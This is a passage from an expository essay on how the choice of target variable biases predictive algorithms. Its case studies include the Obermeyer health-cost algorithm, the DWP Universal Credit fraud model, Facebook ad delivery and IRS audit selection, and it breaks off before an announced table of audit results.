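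Some American universities have pursued a goal of this kind through what Passi and Barocas describe as "financial-aid leveraging". A university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one needy student a full $20,000 tuition scholarship, it can offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000, which brings in $240,000 over four years. The predictions may be excellent, but the practice has increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones. Passi and Barocas quote Cook, who called a similar imaginary process "flawed fundamentally and ethically from the beginning".

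Kleinberg and colleagues have a formula that helps to separate a bad target from a bad goal. Let $D$ be the difference between two groups' averages. Let $f$ be the quantity that truly matters, $g$ the outcome that the designers choose to predict, $h$ the score they would ideally compute from the available features, and $t$ the score that the trained model gives. Then

$$D(t) = D(f) + [D(g)-D(f)] + [D(h)-D(g)] + [D(t)-D(h)]$$

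The equation holds because its terms cancel, and it is useful because each bracket measures one source of bias. The first measures bias from the choice of outcome, the second from the choice of inputs, and the third from training. Kleinberg and colleagues use "structural disadvantage" for $D(f)$, the term that remains when all three brackets are zero.

When the clinic wants to help the sickest, $f$ is severity, and $D(f)$ is zero because the groups are equally ill. Here $g$ is cost, which averages $8,500 and $5,000, so $D(g)$ is $3,500. The inputs and the training add nothing, so the entire gap comes from the choice of outcome. When the owner wants savings, $f$ and $g$ are both savings, which average $1,700 and $1,000 per patient. Now $D(f)$ is $700, all three brackets are zero, and the entire gap counts as structural disadvantage under the formula. But someone who holds that severity is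 what matters, whatever the owner wants, would set $f$ to severity, and the gap would again count as bias from the choice of outcome. The choice of $f$ is a question about the goal, so it can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Why improving the system does not help

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates premise 3 with two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model that rates job candidates, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it scores women lower than men. He collects more ratings of women, and nothing changes. More data helped the smile detector because it was still far from predicting its target as well as possible. The hiring model already predicted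 the ratings well, and its problem was that it predicted ratings rather than ability.

For targets with only two values, such as whether a borrower repays, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved a bound on a model's calibration error in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best predictor that knows both a person's features and their group. With squared loss, the average gap between people's scores and the actual rate of the outcome among people with the same score and group is at most $4\sqrt{\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ is 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04. So a model that performs almost as well as the best predictor is nearly calibrated for each group, even if nobody tried to make it so. In experiments on census data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, ordinary training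 produced models that were fairly close to calibrated for each group, even when the model did not use the group in question.

But the difference between the groups' average scores approaches the difference between their actual rates instead of shrinking in the same way. In the earlier loan example, 82% of one group and 66% of the other would repay, so the average scores must approach 0.82 and 0.66 as training improves. Better training will not answer a good objection to basing loans on predicted repayment. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration should satisfy us only if we are comfortable using unconstrained learning for the task at all.

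Premise 3 needs a qualification, because "better data" can mean new kinds of information as well as more records. New features change $f^*$ itself and can help a disadvantaged group. Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that people from such a group who would turn out to be excellent employees often look less promising in advance, because they have less in common with other excellent employees. Selecting the "best bets" therefore excludes more of the group than selecting the people who would actually perform best. Richer information can at most close the gap between these two selections. Eidelson points out that groups that have had worse opportunities will usually have fewer of the actual best performers too, so even an omniscient employer would hire few of their members. The clinic's predictions are perfect, so it has already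 reached this limit.

Engineers can also look for a different model with nearly the same accuracy. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) compared this option with changing the target. For programmes with a fixed number of places, they examined whose selection could change if engineers swapped one nearly optimal model for another, and whose could change if engineers swapped or combined targets. In data connected with a real health-care algorithm that, like the imaginary clinic's, predicted cost, the choice of target could affect who got a place considerably more than the choice among good models of one target. Their method measures how much these choices can change who is selected, not which target is right, and they designed it for cases in which no target is obviously right.

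### Three routes from the target to unequal outcomes

Passi and Barocas, drawing on Barocas and Selbst, give three reasons why the choice of target can affect groups differently. Accurate data would prevent the problem in some of these cases but not others.

The target may be more common in one group than in another. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a data-entry firm that could judge its staff by how much data they enter or by the hours they work. If women have more to do at home, the hours target may favour men. Even perfectly accurate timesheets would not prevent this, because it requires only a real difference between the groups. The same kind of difference affects the care programme under both goals. Passi and Barocas note that an employer might have a defensible reason for such a target, might choose it deliberately to keep a group out, or might overlook another target that would serve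 the business at least as well and do less harm. The records and the model could be identical in all three cases.

The target may instead be harder to measure in one group. Police records contain arrests, not crimes, and arrests misrepresent who commits crimes in a way that varies by race. A model trained on these records learns the distortion. Testing will not reveal it if the test records have the same fault, because the model will seem accurate whenever its predictions match the faulty labels. Perfect data would prevent this bias if "perfect" means that the label equals what it is supposed to measure, because the police would then know who had committed each crime. But a police force could also have a flawless record of arrests and specify arrest as its target. Nothing would then be mismeasured, and the force would be like the clinic that wanted to help the sickest patients but predicted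 cost. People disagree about whether to call such a case bad data or a bad target.

Finally, the target may be harder to predict in one group, so that the model makes more mistakes about its members. Collecting more records will help if the group has too few, but not if the permitted inputs reveal too little about its members. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that records which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. Suppose 80% of applicants from one school and 40% from another would do the job well, and the firm hires anyone whose predicted chance is above 60%. It hires everyone from the first school and rejects everyone from the second, including the 40% who would have done the job well. The records are accurate, and the model predicts as well as its inputs allow. Adding grades might let the firm identify those applicants. Permitted inputs are part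 of the specification, so this kind of bias can occur even with accurate data, though not if the inputs are rich enough to determine the outcome.

### The objection that the world is biased

Equally ill patients in group 2 cost less, perhaps because they live further from hospitals or because doctors have long given them less treatment. If so, a critic could say that the unfairness lies in the world and that the specification only reflects it. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*, where the data are perfectly measured and sampled but the state of the world still leads the model to unwanted results. Hellström and colleagues also list it separately from specification bias.

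Mayson (2019) writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that prediction "functions like a mirror". It assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if the predicted event was more frequent in one racial group, forecasts will show the same difference, whether a person or a computer makes them. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a difference between groups in a data set does not show that anyone has mismeasured anything. For example, women do more childcare than men, and black households in the United States have about a seventh of the average net worth of white ones. The researchers accept that society may want to adjust predictions or decisions to counter such disadvantages, but describe this as using the algorithm to address bias in the world, not as removing bias that the algorithm introduced.

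The mirror comparison overlooks that someone has to choose what the mirror reflects. Severity and cost are both facts about the same 40 patients, but the groups do not differ in severity and differ greatly in cost. These facts do not determine which measure the clinic should use. Mayson herself says that the key question for racial equity is what any predictive tool predicts, and she observes that most tools described as predicting crime actually predict arrest.

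The same prejudice can push predictions in opposite directions, depending on the target. Suppose managers hire Black applicants only if they are clearly better than the white applicants they would accept. A model that predicts whom the managers would hire will repeat their prejudice. But a model that predicts how well the people they hired perform will learn to favour Black applicants, because Black employees will tend to outperform white employees who looked similar on paper. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses this reversal with an economic model of discrimination. The reversal doesn't always happen. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interview badly. A model of performance would then underrate women. In both cases the data are also unrepresentative, because they cover only people the managers chose. Still, knowing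 that the managers were prejudiced doesn't tell us whom the model will favour.

A designer who decides to copy the world is still making a choice. In 2018, women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion, and report that Google changed its results to include more women. Whether the search shows the actual proportion or more women, someone has decided what it is for.

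The objection is right, however, that a specification does no harm by itself. If patients in group 2 cost $10,000 and $7,000 like those in group 1, ranking by cost would give each group 10 places, and nobody would have reason to object to the target. The unequal result requires both the difference in costs and the decision to rank by cost. The clinic may not have helped cause the difference, but it chose the ranking and could change it at any time. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is morally responsible for it. With that distinction, we can locate a bias in the clinic's specification without blaming the clinic for the history that made ranking by cost harmful.

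The objection is also right that changing the target sometimes does not help. If job performance, sales and customer ratings all reflect the same unequal schooling, every sensible target will disadvantage the same people. The employer could still change another part of the specification, for example by reserving places for them or selecting applicants by lottery. But rules like these can remove almost any gap, so calling the specification biased also requires a reason why the employer should have chosen differently.

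Eidelson discusses two possible reasons. The first, from Deborah Hellman, is that it is wrong to treat an earlier injustice, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim even worse off. The owner does this if doctors wrongly undertreated group 2 and the owner excludes its members because their care therefore costs less. Eidelson prefers a reason based on future effects. When inequality tracks race or sex, it reinforces stereotypes and isolates people from opportunities, and accurate selection tends to continue the pattern. This reason would apply even if the pattern had arisen without wrongdoing.

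Eidelson's argument does not imply that every gap is objectionable. He describes a bank whose accurate predictions of repayment lead it to lend to very few Black applicants. If looser criteria would leave many of the new borrowers bankrupt or without their homes, they might worsen the pattern of inequality, and his argument would then support the strict criteria. Even a better specification may leave the underlying injustice in place. Ranking by severity gives group 2 its 10 places but does not address whatever made its patients' care cost less.

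## Targets that stand in for something else

American hospitals have used predicted cost to choose patients for real programmes like the imaginary clinic with 20 places. These "high-risk care management" programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

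In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools. Companies usually keep such software secret, so outsiders can only guess why it treats groups differently. These researchers had the inputs, the objective, the scores and records of what later happened to the patients.

### Cost in place of health

The records came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All had insurance. The software took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, procedures and past costs, and produced a risk score for the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

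The score predicted total medical spending and was close to calibrated for it. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared scores with spending would have found little wrong.

At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. These counts include only illnesses that doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone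 implied a 30% difference in death rates.

The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spent on average $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Between patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. It can do so without data on race because past spending is one of its inputs.

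Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure why spending differed, but they cite earlier research on possible reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a doctor even when they have insurance, because they lack transport or cannot leave work or their children. Race can also matter directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust of medicine. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

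Black patients' share of those who got in was too small for their share of the illness, but a simple count would have missed this. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which could make the software seem to favour them. They were over-represented because they were sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average against 1.2 for White patients.

The researchers simulated a corrected list to see how much too small the Black share had been. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

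That figure is best read as a measure of how far the ranking by cost departed from equal treatment of equally ill Black and White patients at the cut-off, not as an estimate of what a better model would achieve. The simulation used illness counts from the year after the scores, which no model could have known in advance. It also brought in only Black patients, although some White patients below the cut-off may also have been sicker than people above it. The researchers had to train new models to find out what a different target would achieve in practice.

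### Three targets for the same patients

They trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for under each model.

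| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the group. The models' predictive performance changes much less, by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any column. Obermeyer and colleagues call the performance notably similar, which is fair if the aim is to improve health, but an insurer that cared only about total spending might mind capturing 12.1% of it instead of 16.5%. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies would lose almost nothing by switching, because the chronic conditions model finds patients who account for 18.2% of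 avoidable costs, only half a percentage point less than the total cost model.

Every model in this experiment used the same patients, inputs and training procedure, so the experiment isolates the choice of target, which comparisons between different companies' products could not do. The results also show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to that choice, since an engineer who looked only at the first three columns could reasonably defend any of the targets.

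Doctors decided on most of the patients and could see more about them than the software could, and the researchers conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%. By the researchers' own test, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.83$), so even this may overstate the doctors' effect. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as where a patient's doctor practised, so doctors may have had less freedom to choose patients than the figures suggest.

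### Whether cost was the wrong target

The company that made the software had reasons for predicting cost. Insurance claims record cost precisely, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure. The programmes were also meant partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might plausibly be those the programmes could help most. The whole industry took the same approach. When the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

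But the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, and they increase spending on things such as primary care and help at home. So total cost did not fit the financial purpose particularly well, or the medical one. Even someone who cared only about savings should have preferred avoidable cost, and that change alone raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

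The company accepted the finding. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. That excess fell by 84% in a trial of a label that combined health with cost. The practice continued elsewhere. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review article, says researchers often use medical spending and frequency of treatment to measure health because true health is hard to measure, and warns that both reflect income and insurance as well as illness. The article does not report how many hospitals still choose patients this way.

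### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained to predict mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Their examples come from health care, but they expect the same problem in other fields.

A little algebra shows why detection is hard. Let $A$ be the quantity that a model predicts and $B$ the quantity that its users hope for. ($A$ marked a person's group in earlier formulas; here $G$ does that, with 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients.) Suppose that each illness adds $k$ dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and that Black patients cost $d$ dollars less than equally ill White patients:

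$$A = kB - dG$$

If the score $S$ is calibrated for cost, then people with a score of $s$ cost $s$ on average, whatever their group. Rearranging the equation gives the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score:

$$E[B \mid S=s, G=1] - E[B \mid S=s, G=0] = \frac{d}{k}$$

For example, if $k$ is $2,000 and $d$ is $1,800, the difference is 0.9 illnesses. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means 4 illnesses on average for a White patient and 4.9 for a Black patient. Real medical bills are much less regular, but with them too the gap does not depend on the model's accuracy. A crude model and a perfect one have the same gap as long as both are calibrated for cost, and both will pass any test against cost. The gap becomes visible only when someone measures $B$ separately, and organisations often predict $A$ because they have no good records of $B$. Obermeyer and colleagues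 could find the problem because they had laboratory results as well as bills.

The bills were correct records of spending, and they mismeasured illness only because someone had decided to use them to measure it. The word "mismeasured" can therefore wrongly suggest a fault in the data. In slides for a talk, Mullainathan (2021) traced the problem to an algorithm that optimised the objective it was given, which was not the full objective. He asked why anyone had chosen cost, and answered that people often treat the use of health care and health as the same thing.

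### More information can make a proxy worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy $A$ while making them worse as estimates of $B$, the outcome that $A$ stands in for. Engineers commonly give a model every input they can find, expecting it to use the helpful ones and ignore the rest, and this practice can therefore fail when the target is a proxy.

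Suppose a model already uses inputs $X$, and its designers are thinking of adding $Z$. Let $\hat a_X$ be the best prediction of $A$ from $X$ alone, and $\hat a_{XZ}$ the best prediction from both. Their theorem gives the change in squared error, measured against $B$, which one can write as

$$E\left[(\hat a_{XZ}-B)^2\right] - E\left[(\hat a_X-B)^2\right] = E\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_{XZ} \mid X)\right] - 2\,E\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a_{XZ}, B \mid X)\right]$$

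The variance on the right measures how much the new input separates predictions for people who previously looked the same. It is never negative, so it can only add to the error. The covariance measures how far those changes in prediction agree with differences in $B$. The new input reduces the error only if the covariance is more than half the variance. If the input moves predictions in the wrong direction, or in a direction unrelated to $B$, the error rises. When $A$ differs from $B$ only by independent random noise, this doesn't happen, and extra information generally helps.

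In their leading example, arrests serve as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on whether people offend, adding it to the model will improve forecasts of arrest and worsen forecasts of crime. The researchers tried this on records of 25,918 felony arrests from an American county. Nobody knows how many of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated offences under a range of assumptions. Whether including location helped depended on the assumption.

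The health data allowed a more direct test, because they contain both spending and illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial version of their records that preserves the main statistical patterns without exposing patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models of future cost. The larger model used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the smaller used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who met this threshold and more Black patients.

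Both models predicted future spending, which was the wrong target. The smaller model did better because it left out past spending, which predicts future spending very well but partly reflects how easily someone can get care. Without it, the model had to estimate costs from illness, which brought its predictions closer to what the programme needed.

The result limits the earlier point that richer information can help a disadvantaged group. Better inputs helped the imaginary employer recognise excellent workers because the target was excellence. When the target is a proxy, designers need to know how an input relates to $B$, but ordinary tests measure only how it relates to $A$. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring $B$ directly for a small sample, even if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. If nobody can measure $B$, designers have to choose inputs based on assumptions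 about how the proxy came about.

### Outcomes under the care patients actually received

Predicting illness instead of cost removes an obvious mismatch, but a subtler one can remain. The pneumonia model that Tal discusses did predict a health outcome, death, but it predicted each patient's risk under the care patients actually received, rather than the risk if all patients received equal care.

Let $O$ be 1 if a patient dies, let $x$ be the patient's features, and let $i$ be the kind of care. The death rate in the records is an average over the kinds of care that such patients receive:

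$$P(O=1 \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x, i)$$

A model trained on the records learns the left-hand side, but the doctor wants to compare patients with $i$ held fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients would die on an ordinary ward, and that intensive care lowers the rate for asthma patients to 5%. If 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care and everyone else goes to the ward, the recorded death rate for asthma patients is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 6.5\%$. The rate for other patients is 10%, so a perfect model of the records will rank asthma patients as safer, although they would be twice as likely to die if both groups were on the ward.

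Tal distinguishes this from using cost to represent illness, which he calls *proxy bias*, because cost and illness are different kinds of thing, whereas in the pneumonia records both the recorded outcome and the intended target were death. He also distinguishes it from errors in the records, such as an unrecorded death, and from tests that miss a disease.

Measures of illness can also depend on the care patients received. Tal gives the example of a skin-cancer model whose labels are biopsy results. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so records of early cancers may leave many of them out even if every biopsy is correct. The count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues proposed as a better target might have a similar problem. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and Black patients in their sample made fewer outpatient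 visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, a ranking by recorded conditions would still place them too low, though much less so than a ranking by cost.

Accuracy figures did not reveal the problem in the pneumonia project. A neural network trained on the same records predicted deaths well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time. The problem was discovered because another program produced readable rules, and doctors who saw the rule about asthma could explain it. More records from the same hospital would have contained the same pattern and made the rule look more certain.

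Tal's proposed remedy comes from the science of measurement. The definition of a second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock's conditions depart from the definition, correct the reading, and report the remaining uncertainty. Tal wants developers to treat medical predictions similarly, by stating which conditions ought to be equal, estimating how far the records depart from them, and reporting accuracy against the quantity that doctors want. On this view, correcting the asthma patients' scores makes the model both fairer and more accurate, which avoids the usual trade-off between the two.

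Medicine is in a somewhat weaker position than this comparison suggests. Physicists can test their theories of what disturbs a clock, but hospitals know much less about how patients would have fared under care they never received. People can also disagree about what to hold equal. Tal himself notes that it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnoses they would have received as adults. Some users also want to predict actual outcomes. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need next winter should predict what will happen under its usual care, so the model that was dangerous for deciding admissions could work well for that purpose.

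### Incorrect claims in place of fraud

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Claimants have to wait for their first payment, but they can request an advance and repay it later. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began taking these requests online, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected frauds in roughly 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In 2021 the department introduced a model that scores requests and sends the riskiest to a member of staff. According to Big Brother Watch's *Suspicion by Design*, the model profiled around a million people in one year.

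Fraud is difficult to use as a target because it requires intent. Coston (2026) writes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the department instead used whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers both honest mistakes and deliberate lies. This would matter for fairness if some groups make more mistakes than others, perhaps because their circumstances are complicated or the form is not in their first language. For example, two groups of 1,000 claimants might each have 20 fraudulent claims, while the first group makes 30 honest mistakes and the second makes 80. A perfect predictor of incorrect claims would flag 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second. The groups are equally dishonest, but 80 innocent people in the second would face a fraud check, compared with 30 in the first.

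There is less evidence about the real target here than in the health case. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes an algorithm that looks for patterns in past claims "containing fraud or error". In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) studied 51 freedom-of-information requests to the department and likewise describe models that look for possible fraud or error. The department's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, released in December 2025, gives the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent, but describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". The department withholds most details of the data on the ground that they could help criminals, so outsiders cannot check whether a mistake and a fraud receive the same label.

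There is more evidence about whom the model flags. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported on the DWP's own analysis from February 2024, which a charity had obtained. It found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but deletions in the released copy hid which age groups did worse and whether disabled people did better or worse than others. Coston says that the model made more errors for some groups, and wrongly attributes the findings to independent investigators.

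The department's fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred members of each group to staff and how often those referrals were "correct". In the table, a ratio of 1 means that a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct-referral rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
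| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 55 to 65 fared badly by both measures, since the model referred them almost three times as often and was wrong about them more often. (For people over 65 the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.) Claimants who reported an illness were much less likely to be checked. Non-UK nationals are the hardest case to interpret. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, but staff refused about the same share of the referred requests from each group, so the referrals met the standard of predictive parity.

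That reassurance depends on what "correct" means. In the statistical part of its assessment, DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the payment, but elsewhere it describes the same outcomes as requests that staff confirmed to be fraudulent. If staff also refuse requests that contain honest mistakes, equal rates of refusal do not show equal rates of fraud. The audit would then test the model against the same stand-in it had learned to predict, much like checking the health scores against cost. DWP also says that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a false request may show the characteristics of a group the fraudster does not belong to.

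The stakes for each person are lower than in the health case. Staff always make the decision without seeing the risk score, and the median delay for people who turn out to be entitled to the money is one day. The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model, but promised to retrain it because of the results for age and nationality. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported in April that the model was still in use. Over three years it had led staff to reject about 7,000 requests and had directly saved less than £5 million, and the department would not say whether this exceeded the system's cost. The department had four more machine-learning models in development and testing when the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) appeared.

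Retraining may well help older claimants if the present model is simply poor at predicting which of their requests staff will refuse. But if the labels mix mistakes with fraud, a retrained model will learn the same mixture more accurately. To separate mistakes from fraud, staff would have to record why they refused each request, including whether they thought the claimant meant to deceive.

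## Goals that disadvantage a group even when pursued exactly

The imaginary clinic owner who wanted only savings had a target that matched the goal exactly, so patients who lost out could object only to the goal or to how the owner pursued it. Real cases include American colleges, advertising platforms and the US tax agency, all of which can claim respectable aims.

### Scholarships as discounts

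Financial-aid leveraging uses scholarships as discounts. In an example that Passi and Barocas take from Quirk, a college gains $240,000 over four years by splitting one needy student's full-tuition award of $20,000 a year among four wealthier applicants. The gain depends on correctly predicting which applicants would enroll only with a discount. If one of the four would have enrolled at full price, the college would have received that student's $20,000 a year anyway, so its gain falls to $160,000. If all four would have enrolled at full price, the college loses $80,000.

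The college therefore needs to predict how each applicant responds to price. If $p(d)$ is the probability that an applicant enrols when offered a discount of $d$, the college can expect $p(d)(20{,}000 - d)$ dollars a year from the offer. Suppose a $5,000 discount raises a wealthy applicant's probability of enrolling from 0.2 to 0.5. The expected tuition rises from $4,000 to $7,500. A poorer applicant who can pay only $2,000 needs a discount of $18,000, and brings in $2,000 even if certain to enrol. The college prefers the wealthy applicant even though it has judged both applicants correctly, and better data on family finances would only make it more confident in that preference.

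Writers disagree about what to blame. Danielson sees data mining itself as a threat to equality and meritocracy, because it increasingly shapes how colleges recruit. Cook blames the goal, and says the results would have differed if the college had sought the most diverse student body that met a certain graduation rate. Passi and Barocas think both overlook the work between the goal and the data mining, such as deciding what makes a good student and how to weigh quality against cost and diversity. Cook seems closest to the truth about leveraging, because the same predictions could serve the opposite purpose. A college that knows $p(d)$ for every applicant could use it to find the smallest grant that would let each poor student attend, and so help as many of them as possible.

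### Advertisements that go to the cheapest audience

In 2019 the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported that fewer women than men saw an online advertisement for careers in science and technology, although the advertiser meant it to reach both equally. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it. Other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching young women, a prized audience, so a system designed to get the most views for the money bought more views by men.

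Suppose an advertiser pays 1 cent for each view by a man and 1.25 cents for each view by a woman. A budget of $90 buys 9,000 views by men, or 4,000 by men and 4,000 by women. If the objective is to get as many views as possible, and enough men are available, the system should show the advertisement only to men. Reaching both sexes equally would give the advertiser 1,000 fewer views, a loss of 11%.

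In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether Facebook's delivery system skews an ad's audience when the advertiser has not asked it to. An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as the most views or the most clicks. Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes that person. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers how relevant it expects each ad to be to that person. The researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which appeared millions of times.

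To isolate the effect of money, researchers ran identical Facebook advertisements for the same audience with different budgets. The people who saw them were over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% men when it was high. Content mattered more than budget: with the same requested audience, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% men, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90% women. The researchers then advertised real jobs and asked Facebook to seek clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. For housing advertisements, the audience was over 72% Black for some and about 51% Black for others.

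The budget experiment is the better evidence about the objective, because only the budget differed. The job results could also reflect poor predictions. If men really are more likely to click on lumber jobs, a system designed to maximize clicks is doing what the advertiser asked, but Facebook might have exaggerated the difference. One experiment suggests that its predictions can be wrong. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a blank white square, and Facebook still delivered them to different audiences. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have predicted relevance from the image files. Ali and colleagues caution that their results apply to their own advertisements, not to housing or job advertising in general.

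In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why men and women are shown different job ads. They paired ads for jobs that had similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, the ads' audiences differed by sex in the same direction as the workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce it.

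By then, Facebook had agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from choosing audiences by age or sex in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, but its delivery system could still produce the same result. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to change delivery as well. Meta kept the delivery system's objective and added a constraint. Its "variance reduction system", introduced for housing advertisements in 2023, compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow differences by sex and estimated race.

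### Which tax errors to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits roughly one individual tax return in 200 and has used models to help choose them since the 1970s. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied how the choice of target for such models affects people with different incomes. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, because ordinary audits cover mostly people whom the IRS already suspects and provide little information about everyone else.

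The researchers trained one model to predict the chance that a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and another to predict how many dollars they had understated. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $300 and another has a 60% chance of owing an extra $50,000. The first model ranks the $300 case higher. The second predicts $285 for that case and $30,000 for the other, so it ranks the $50,000 case higher. The table shows the results of selecting the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions from each model.

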